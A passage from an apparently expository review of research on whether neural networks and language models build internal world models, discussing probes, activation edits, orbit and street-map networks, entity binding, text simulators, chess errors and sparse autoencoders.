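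The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in activation space where the angle encodes the direction from the current junction to the destination. When they set this angle themselves, the taxi travelled in roughly the chosen direction, with a median error of 18° over up to 12 moves. When they deleted the plane, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

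### How overlapping directions cause wrong turns

The network represents more than 4,500 junctions as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation among these directions lies in only 244 dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so a strong signal for one junction also produces weaker readings for others.

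On average, the cosine between a junction's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 0.67. If the signal for the true junction has strength s, the reading for its neighbour is therefore 0.67s, and the true junction leads by 0.33s. Beckmann and colleagues repaired weak signals by raising them to 509, which gives a lead of 168. In one type of failure, the median strength was 244, which gives a lead of only 81. Noise that typically shifts a reading by about 50 can easily reverse the smaller lead but will rarely reverse the larger one. If the two directions were at right angles, a signal of strength 244 would give the true junction a lead of 244.

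When the wrong junction has the strongest signal, the network may predict a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Often, though, the move is legal at both, because junctions with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. On the street with four junctions, a network that briefly confused junctions 2 and 3 would still predict a legal next move, and its record of earlier positions could correct the error before it led to an illegal one.

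The signal for the current position weakens in situations that were rare in training. The 2024 test routes connected junctions typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. On ordinary rides, only 0.1% of states come after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. On the test routes, 5.4% of states did, and these states accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

To check this explanation, the researchers added the direction for the taxi's true junction to the activations after every move. The results improved on all three tests:

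| Test | Original network | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Test routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The map is therefore usable when the network has the right position. But the researchers had to supply that position from outside, and even then 28% of the routes with detours failed. Overlap between similar directions doesn't explain every error. In 29% of the illegal moves on the test routes and 49% of those on detours, the signal had become so weak that the strongest competing signal was for a junction whose direction overlapped little with the true one's.

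The analysis also shows that a network can recognise that two routes lead to the same junction and still get a low compression score, because it makes mistakes during long continuations. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same junction, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the network's activations placed the taxi at the correct junction after both routes. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 away. The test can also be too lenient, because two routes count as equivalent if the network makes the same mistakes after both. Early in its training, a smaller network scored 0.40 although it completed only 1.8% of test routes without an illegal move.

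### What the two analyses establish about Manhattan

Illegal moves and inconsistent continuations therefore don't show that a network has no map, because a network can represent a map accurately and still fail to track its position on it. However, Vafa and colleagues define recovery by what a model outputs, and by that definition the random-walk network still hasn't recovered Manhattan's street map. Someone who needs directions during a long series of road closures has good reason to care more about the output than the activations.

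Their verdict also largely stands for the networks trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths. By the measure that gave 99.6% for random walks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of junctions from these two. A linear probe on the network trained on shortest paths was right 92% of the time. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to move the taxi to another junction, the network chose the right next move in only about 21% of cases. The network contained the information but seems to have made little use of it in that form. It also had a working goal compass, which may partly explain how it found shortest paths without a good map.

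Random walks cover many more routes than shortest paths do, and this probably matters more than the network's design. Two smaller networks trained on random walks had internal maps about as accurate as the large one's, and completed about 97% of the test routes without an illegal move. They had trained on each walk six times instead of once, which may have helped them keep track of their position. Beckmann and colleagues studied the causes of error in detail in only one network, in a world with a fixed number of states and no element of chance, so a language model's mistakes about a story may have different causes.

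### From orbits to forces

A network might also represent states well enough to predict the next token but not use them for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by studying how trained networks generalize from a few examples of a new task. They call their method an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to extend limited examples in one way rather than another.

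Suppose someone paints each of the four junctions black or white at random. A network receives a few routes, each with the colour of the junction where it ends, and must then predict the colour for other routes. A network that relies on position should give the same colour to all routes that end at junction 2. Over many random paintings, it should also often give different colours to routes that end at junctions 2 and 3. The actual probe uses the same method, with 100 random labellings and 100 examples of each. It produces one score for treating routes to the same state alike and another for telling different states apart. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the network's answers are uninformative.

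On a line with five positions, a transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but its two scores were only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, training the transformer to predict moves didn't improve either score. But when the researchers then fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs on the board, it got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% without the earlier training on moves. So training on moves helped with at least one other task about the board, a benefit the probe's scores didn't reflect.

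In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance or the second mass. For comparison, they tested a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities to predict the force in a new case from the two most similar known cases. The search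 recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions every time, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that had the right states.

But an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. The force on the planet is proportional to its mass, and its acceleration is the force divided by that mass, so the mass cancels out and the acceleration depends only on the star's mass and the distance. A light planet and a heavy one with the same position and velocity follow the same path. If a state is a class of histories with the same futures, the planet's mass isn't part of the state, and even a perfect predictor of orbits doesn't need to represent it. Asking the network for the force therefore partly tests it on the planet's mass, which it couldn't have learned.

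Two checks make it unlikely that the missing mass explains the whole failure. When they fitted the formulas, the researchers gave the network the true force at two points of each test orbit, from which it could have inferred the effect of the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula for that network, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

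If the networks don't group histories by true state, they may group them by which moves are legal next. Vafa and colleagues found that on the line and in Othello, networks were more likely to treat two different states alike if both allowed the same next moves. They see this grouping as a substitute for the real state. The Manhattan network also places junctions with the same legal moves close together, but it represents nearly all junctions distinctly, so such grouping doesn't rule out a detailed map.

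### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the design of the orbit network. The network represented positions as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 intervals. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear fit to recover the coordinates from the token vectors, the R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A network that places points this imprecisely can't calculate distances well, let alone forces.

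They made three changes, none of which gave the network the law of gravitation. First, they entered coordinates as continuous numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Second, to teach the network to correct such errors, they added noise to the earlier positions during training. Third, they varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

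Newton's laws need only the last two positions to predict the next one. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the current one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)², where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration at that distance is also 1, with Δt = 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so gravity shifts this by (−0.04, 0) to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

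When the network could use only two positions, linear probes recovered the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, so Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian.

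The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This complicates Sutskever's claim that better prediction leads to a more detailed representation of the underlying process, since the Keplerian network represented only a regularity in the orbits, while the less accurate network represented what causes them. For a single planet and a fixed sun, an ellipse and the planet's place on it determine all of the planet's future motion, so the Keplerian network could be fully coherent within that domain. But like an orrery, it reproduces the orbits without simulating their cause, and ellipses would be of little help if a second star passed by.

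These results don't directly refute the 2025 study. Liu and colleagues used one planet and gave every sun the same mass. In the earlier simulations the star's mass varied, and a planet curves more sharply around a heavier star, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues also relied entirely on probes and didn't change the force in the activations to see whether the predictions changed too. Still, it is hard to see how the network could predict accurately from only two positions without computing something equivalent to the acceleration. They also didn't fine-tune their networks to predict forces, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would pass the test that the original one failed.

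### Exact rules and unseen transitions

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) reports a similar gap between accurate predictions and exact rules. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells that all change at each step according to one rule. Here, a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. This gives 2 × 9 = 18 possible situations, and so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. A network receives eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid that follows an unfamiliar rule, and must predict the next eight.

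A standard convolutional network, which processes small patches of an image, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but got all 512 cells right in only 18.9% of sequences. As with compression scores, rare errors add up. Even with 99.9% accuracy per cell, independent errors would spoil 40% of sequences. A small transformer got 25.8% of sequences completely right, and one with about 40 times as many parameters got 52.7%. But when Guo and Liu attached each cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame to its token, the small transformer's score rose to 99.9%. Each token then contained both a situation and its outcome, so the network could look up what had happened in the same situation before. As with the orbits, the network's design mattered more than its size. Both fixes also depended on researchers already knowing what kind of rule they wanted the network to find.

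A coherent model should also correctly predict transitions it has never seen if other transitions imply them. Someone who knows that E leads from junction 2 to junction 3, and that W reverses E, can infer that W leads from 3 to 2. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states with regularities like this one. They withheld 5% of the transitions from training, all of which could be inferred from the regularity and the remaining transitions. Networks that saw every state along a path learned the training transitions but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. When networks saw only the starting state and the actions, accuracy on the withheld transitions rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of regularity, including reversal. It stayed at chance for worlds in which repeating an action a fixed number of times leads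 back to the start.

A network that is shown every state can fit the training data with a table of individual transitions. If intermediate states are hidden, it has to combine transitions, which seems to favour a representation consistent with the regularity. The taxi routes also left out the junctions between the origin and the destination, which may have helped the random-walk network learn a map.

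## Objects, places and situations in language models

The networks trained on street routes and orbits each learned from one kind of sequence with one set of rules. Ordinary text describes a different situation in almost every document, so a language model has to build any record of who has what from a few new sentences.

### Beakers and chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas looked for such records in the language models BART and T5. Each model has an encoder, which turns the whole input into vectors, and a decoder, which generates a continuation. The researchers took versions pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on text from two small worlds. In Alchemy, each text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld is a text adventure with rooms, doors and containers.

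The text often doesn't state the consequences of an action. If a chest contains only a key, "You pick up the key" makes the chest empty without mentioning it. A linear probe was used to predict from the encoder's vectors which statements, such as "the chest is empty", were true at the end of the text. For a beaker, the probe's input was only the vectors for the words that described the beaker's initial contents. These vectors could reflect later events because the encoder processes the whole text at once, whereas in an ordinary next-token predictor the activations for a word can't depend on later words.

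The table shows how often the probe got everything right about one object, and about the whole situation.

| Method | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: all beakers | TextWorld: one object | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

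T5 contained information about changes, but its lead for single beakers was modest and came mostly from pretraining. The probe on T5 without fine-tuning got 74.1% of beakers right, compared with 62.8% for the best network that was fine-tuned but not pretrained.

The researchers then edited the vectors. They wrote two texts with the same initial beakers, the first ending with an instruction to empty beaker 1 and the second with an instruction to empty beaker 2. After encoding both, they replaced the vectors for the description of beaker 2 in the first encoding with those from the second. No text had produced this mixture, but if the decoder relies on the vectors, it should treat both beakers as empty and not generate instructions to pour from them. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited encodings.

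The 2022 thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* evaluated language models on Alchemy by their predictions instead of with a probe, and reported contrary results. It also reported that training a model to describe the state as an additional task significantly improved both its tracking of the state and its language modelling.

At a 2024 lecture, *Language Models as World Models*, an audience member asked Jacob Andreas what the probe was detecting. He answered that the model probably keeps, for each object, the most recent text about it and what that text implies. This is more like a set of notes on each object than a picture of the room. But the notes include facts that nobody wrote down, such as the chest being empty, and the edits show that the model uses them.

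### Latitude, longitude and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for knowledge about the real world that a model carries from one text to the next. They gave Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters the names of places and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear map from these activations to latitude and longitude, and another from the activations for names of things with known dates to those dates. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the map is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples. The paper concluded that language models learn "literal world models".

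*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused the same data with a method that looks for curved shapes as well as straight directions. The data covered 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The paper fitted the method on half of each set and tested it on the rest. It found one structure for time and another for space in the residual stream of the smallest Llama 2 model.

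The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results of the 2023 paper but rejected its conclusion. Texts that mention Dallas also tend to mention Austin and Texas, so a place's rough location can be inferred from the names that appear alongside it. Researchers had recovered geography from word statistics in 2009 and 2017, without large language models. Marcus argued that this kind of correlation is no substitute for a map. One of the paper's figures placed several North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

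His colleague Ernest Davis proposed choosing a city that the probe places in the ocean and asking the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model uses the positions that the probe finds, its answer should be wrong by a corresponding amount. Davis bet that it wouldn't be, and said that this would be evidence that the model doesn't use its supposed map.

A wrong distance that matched the position read by the probe would indeed be hard to explain without a map. A correct distance would prove less than Davis suggests, because the probe may have misread a position that the model represents correctly, or the model may have memorised the distance. An intervention avoids both problems. Researchers could shift the activations for Lyon until a probe reads a position in Japan, then ask the model how far Lyon is from Seoul, which sea is nearest, and whether the sun rises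 in Lyon before it rises in Paris. If the answers all fitted the new position, the model would be using something like a map. If the model only named Japan as the country, the edit might just have activated the word "Japan".

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment on two language models by Chen and colleagues. They moved a model's activations for a city away from the position that a probe identified as correct, and the model became much worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of". This makes it likely that the model uses the direction the probe found. But a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than the Othello edits, which produced moves that were right for the edited board. The paper also questions whether true answers were the right standard for the two models, since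 they were trained only to predict text. By that argument, a model succeeds if it predicts what people would write about Tokyo.

Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180° to 180°, although the two ends meet. Places at 179° and −179° are 2° apart on the globe but 358° apart on the line. However, the line comes from the probe, which can only produce a line. A linear probe for colour similarly missed how Othello-GPT represents discs. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested whether the vectors for place names reflect a circle. One comparison found a strong correlation (r = 0.931), which the paper cautiously interprets as a sign that the model may represent longitude as circular.

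### Keeping track of who has what

To answer questions about a story, a model needs facts about each item in it and also has to record which items belong together, which researchers call binding. Nobody could tell from the list "Bob, Carla, bottle, cup, beer, coffee" who filled which container with what.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models attach a label, called a binding ID, to each item. In a text about where two people live, the activations for one person's name and city would carry label 0, and those for the other person's would carry label 1. To say where someone lives, the model looks for the city with the same label as the name. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the two cities' activations, the model still matched each person with the right city, because the labels had moved with the cities.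 The labels are an abstraction, since the same matching procedure works for any names and places.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct produces an answer, from start to finish. In a story in their format, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt ends with a colon, and the model has to answer immediately after it.

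The model labels characters, objects and contents by their order of appearance. The table follows these labels through the text.

| Token | What its activations hold | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Bob" and "bottle" | "character 1" and "object 1" | 20–34 |
| "beer" | "contents 1", with copies of "character 1" and "object 1" | 33–38 |
| "Carla" and "cup" | "character 2" and "object 2" | 20–34 |
| "coffee" | "contents 2", with copies of "character 2" and "object 2" | 33–38 |
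| the final colon | "character 2" and "object 2", from the question | by 34 |
| the final colon | "contents 2" | 34–52 |
| the final colon | the word "coffee" | from 56 |

The model therefore retrieves information from the story in two steps, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. At the colon, attention compares the labels from the question with those stored at earlier tokens. They match at "coffee", and attention brings back the label "contents 2". It then uses this label to find "coffee" again and bring back the word itself. This suits a predictor that has to process the story before it receives the question, because it can store labels during the story and search them when the question arrives.

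### Exchanging the contents of the bottle and the cup

To check this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories and copied activations from one run into the other. In one experiment, the other story introduced Carla and her cup first and used new drinks, so its correct answer was tea. They copied the activations at the colon from that run into the run on the original story. When they copied a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this because Carla's drink came first in the other story, so the colon held the label "contents 1", which leads to beer in the original story.

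Another experiment swapped the labels on the two drinks without changing the text of the original story. The researchers first ran the model on a version with the two sentences about the drinks reversed, so that "beer" carried the labels for character 2, object 2 and contents 2, and "coffee" carried the labels ending in 1. They then copied the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from this run into the same words of the original story. The question about Carla still produced the labels "character 2" and "object 2", but these now matched the labels on "beer", so the model answered that the cup contained beer. The swap worked best at layers 33 to 38. It had no such effect in earlier layers, because the labels hadn't yet reached these words.

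The same method showed how the model handles beliefs that depend on what a character sees. If neither character can observe the other, the right answer to what Bob believes is in the cup is "unknown". If a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla, the right answer is "coffee". The model forms a further label at that sentence and later uses it to look up what Carla did. Replacing the activations for the whole sentence about whether Bob can observe Carla with those from a story where he can changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee", but only at layers 10 to 23. Between layers 23 and 31, the researchers also had to replace the activations for the question and answer, and after layer 31 they had to replace only those.

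These interventions are as specific as the Othello edits, and the models are much larger and were trained on ordinary text. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. But they ran each experiment on 80 short stories, each with only two characters, about which the model had already answered questions correctly. All three models had also had further training after pretraining. The labels record the order of words in the text, which is enough for stories in which nobody empties a container once it has been filled.

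With more characters, order alone works less well. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that labels based on position are reliable near the beginning and end of a text but less so in the middle. The models supplement these labels with two other signals, one that identifies an item by the word paired with it and one that points to the item directly.

### Above, below and behind

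*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace in the activations of a small Llama model, in which directions correspond to spatial relations between objects. The researchers then asked the model where an object was and added a vector for one of these directions just before it answered. The model gave the intended answer in 100 of 100 cases each for "above", "below" and "left", and in 79 for "right", but in only 5 for "behind".

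The paper concludes that the model uses this spatial representation. The results support that for up, down and left, and mostly for right, but without a usable "behind" the representation isn't fully three-dimensional. A vector that only made the word "above" more probable would also pass the test, without changing the position of any object in the representation. Suppose the text puts a book above a lamp, and the edit makes the model place a cup above the book. Asking where the cup is relative to the lamp would show whether the edit had changed the arrangement or only the word.

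### A grid that the model learns but can't use

A model might also build a structure while processing a single prompt. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed unrelated words on a grid and gave a model only the words along a random walk, which always moved to a neighbouring square. After enough steps, the activations for neighbouring words became similar, whatever the words normally mean.

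One measure of this is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, divided by the sum for all pairs. A lower value means that the activations reflect the hidden layout better. Suppose three words lie on a line in the order A, B, C, and their vectors sit at 0, 1 and 2. The neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 = 2 and all pairs together contribute 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the measure is 2/6, or 0.33. If the vectors for B and C swapped places, it would be 5/6, or 0.83.

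In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use this layout. Three sizes of Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reliably predicted a valid next word when it came immediately after the walk. When the walk was in a user's message and the models had to reply after a few formatting tokens, they often failed, although their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

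In a harder task, the prompt continued with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4 × 4 grid, models got about 40% right for rules of one or two steps down. For one step down, that is hardly better than the 33.3% expected from picking at random among the words seen next to the given one. On 5 × 5 grids, the models generally did worse.

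Some of the models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The words' activations reflected the grid less well in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk. The model had built the layout but hadn't carried it over to the examples, where it was needed, much as Davis suspected of the map of cities.

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which can reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the coordinates were written out, both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. Lepori and colleagues couldn't inspect these models' activations, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk and counted as correct any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. The models sometimes failed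 even by this generous standard, so part of their difficulty was finding the layout. Newer models may do better, and nobody has shown how well people would do on a walk through 1,500 words.

### Language models as text simulators

On Andreas's scale, the coordinates of cities are at the level of a map, and the labels in the restaurant story record a single arrangement. To reach the level of an orrery or a simulator, a model has to predict how a situation changes. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) tested this by using language models in place of the environments of five text-based tasks. The model receives the history and an action, such as opening a drawer, and has to write what happens next and whether the task is complete.

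The environments are a household (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). The table gives the share of predictions that exactly matched the real response.

| Model | Household | Science | Adventure | Shop | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
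| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

The low scores partly reflect wording, since the same state can be described in several ways in the adventures and only an exact match counts as correct. Still, errors add up over many steps, as they did on the taxi routes. If errors are independent, 77% accuracy per step would leave only 7% of ten-step household sequences fully correct, compared with 99% for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning used tens of thousands of recorded interactions, which ordinary text doesn't offer. But Zhu points out that the training objective can still be next-token prediction, applied to records of actions and responses.

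To test longer sequences, Li, Wang and colleagues let other language models attempt tasks inside the simulation and then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the success rate of the same models acting directly in the real environment. With Qwen as the simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 for the household, 0.91 for science and 0.92 for the adventures, but 0.67 for the shop, where the simulator has to invent search results. When they supplied the real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o in the shop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

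A simulator can be too lenient even when its average score is good. GPT-4o-mini completed every simulated adventure, but only 69% of those action sequences worked in the real game, compared with a 97% success rate when it played the real game directly. The simulator was trained on records from the stronger GPT-4o, so it had seen fewer of the odd actions that a weaker player takes. In a smaller experiment on the science tasks, training on records from four different models raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

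Success rates in simulated households stayed close to the real ones even when the layout or the type of room was new, so the simulator wasn't just repeating rooms it had memorised. In the shop, a purchase ends the task, so the researchers let models simulate a purchase before making it. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. Models that learned to predict the environment before reinforcement learning also performed better afterwards. Li, Wang and colleagues reported a gain of 15% on the science tasks.

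Unlike an orrery, which only turns, these simulators predict the effects of different actions. But their training covered the same kinds of household and the same rules that they had to simulate. Andreas's simulator of gravity can also predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier. An equivalent test here would begin with a sentence describing a house where refrigerators heat food. It would show whether the model computes outcomes from causes it can change, or has learned what usually follows each action.

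### Illegal moves in chess

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus argues that chatbots lack world models altogether. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. His main example is chess. The training text contains the rules many times over, along with huge numbers of games. A chatbot can get through the opening by recalling common sequences, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, so memory no longer helps and the chatbot starts to make illegal moves.

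When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly explained that only knights jump, but in a game a reader sent him, it moved its queen over a knight. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried an illegal capture with a pawn that was shielding its king from the black queen. Mathieu Acher, the computer scientist who supplied that example, provoked illegal moves from o3 after four and six moves, and saw no sign of progress in reasoning models.

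These examples show that a model can state a rule without applying it, just as the Gemma models could hold a grid in their activations without using it. They don't show that chatbots lack an internal board. The Manhattan network had an accurate map and still made illegal turns when it lost track of its position, and a chess player who knows where every piece is can overlook that a pawn is pinned. The training objective doesn't explain the failures either, because Karvonen's chess network also learned by predicting text, and it used an internal board that he could edit. Marcus's wider claim that nobody can point to where a language model keeps its knowledge of a character is too strong. For a story of a few sentences, Prakash and colleagues located the tokens and layers that hold what Carla put in the cup, and changed that information.

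The chess examples are also individual games from mid-2025, and OpenAI has released several models since o3. These games can't establish the rate of illegal moves even for the models that played them, let alone for current models. To measure that rate, a program would have to check every move in many games, including games that leave the well-known openings early.

In 2023, Marcus suggested that it would be more informative to stop a game after 37 moves and ask how many white bishops remain or what happened to a particular pawn. A model that has lost track of the board should get such questions wrong, whereas one that answers them correctly but still moves a pinned pawn is tracking the position and misapplying a rule.

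## Concepts and inference steps in language models

Unlike the labels that Llama attached to Carla's cup, which applied only within one story, a concept such as *spider* or *impossible* can come up in many different texts. A model that has the concept must be able to produce much the same internal state each time. Researchers have looked for such states, and for signs that a model moves from one to another when it draws a conclusion.

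### Concept or word detector

Suppose a direction in a model's activations has a high value whenever the text contains the words "Golden Gate Bridge". It might only detect that string. If it represents the bridge, it should also respond to "the red bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay", to the bridge's name in Japanese and, in a model that accepts images, to a photograph of the bridge. It must also stay low for Alcatraz and cable cars, because a direction for Californian tourism would respond to all the bridge examples too.

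Altering the direction should then change the output in ways that fit the bridge. A weak version of this test checks only whether the model says "bridge" more often, which could happen because the direction promotes that word. In a stronger test, researchers replace the model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge with that of London's Tower Bridge and ask about the local currency. If the answer changes from dollars to pounds, later steps must be using the state to represent a particular bridge in a particular place.

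In 2024 the best-known candidate was the Golden Gate direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers found it using only text, but it also responded to photographs of the bridge, which is good evidence that it wasn't a word detector. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. That result falls well short of passing the currency test. Later experiments with other concepts and newer models have come closer.

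### How sparse autoencoders find features

The Golden Gate direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. It deals with superposition, the overlap that arises when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder calculates how active each feature i is, then adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those proportions:

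fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ and dᵢ and the constants to minimise |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ, with every dᵢ kept at length 1. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, with a strength set by λ, so the autoencoder learns to leave most features at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and name the feature after what those texts have in common. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features.

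One of the method's known faults is that a feature often splits into narrower ones when researchers train a larger autoencoder. In 2023 an Anthropic team found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, became three features in a larger autoencoder. There may be no autoencoder size at which the list of features matches the model's own list of concepts.

In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described another fault, absorption. A feature for words that begin with S may respond to most such words but not to "short", because a feature for that particular word also encodes its initial S. The penalty on feature activity encourages this. Suppose the activations for "short" contain two perpendicular directions of strength 1, one for the initial S and one for the word. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway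 between the directions can rebuild the same vector with an activity of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The autoencoder then causes the gap in the S feature, and the model itself may represent the initial S perfectly well.

Some features may also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters, and the features scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability as those from trained transformers. Some patterns in text survive a pass through a random network, as information about the moves did in the untrained copies of Othello-GPT. Autoencoders also miss concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A feature's name is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and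 failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Cooling a drink with snow, fire or yesterday

Researchers who already know which distinction they want to find can use a simpler method. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (*Is This Just Fantasy?*, 2025) looked for the difference between events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). Sentences like these come from Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Shades of Zero* (2025), an experiment in which people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rated the likelihood of both as close to zero, so likelihood alone is not enough to distinguish them.

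Lepori and colleagues ran language models on pairs of sentences that differed in one phrase and recorded the activations at the final full stop. For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference in activations over many sentence pairs to get a single direction. To classify a new sentence pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction. As a comparison, they used the probability the model gave to each whole sentence.

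The researchers also tested the directions on other kinds of sentences. The impossible events used to find the directions broke laws of physics, for example, while the new ones included a person being born with two wings. Some pairs were designed to mislead. In one type, both sentences used the same words, as in "The laptop bought the teacher" and "The teacher bought the laptop." In the second type, a nonsensical event described in related words, such as research funded by a microscope, was paired with a merely odd one, such as research funded by a traveller. Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on the second type, but the directions still worked. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?*, the directions distinguished even improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

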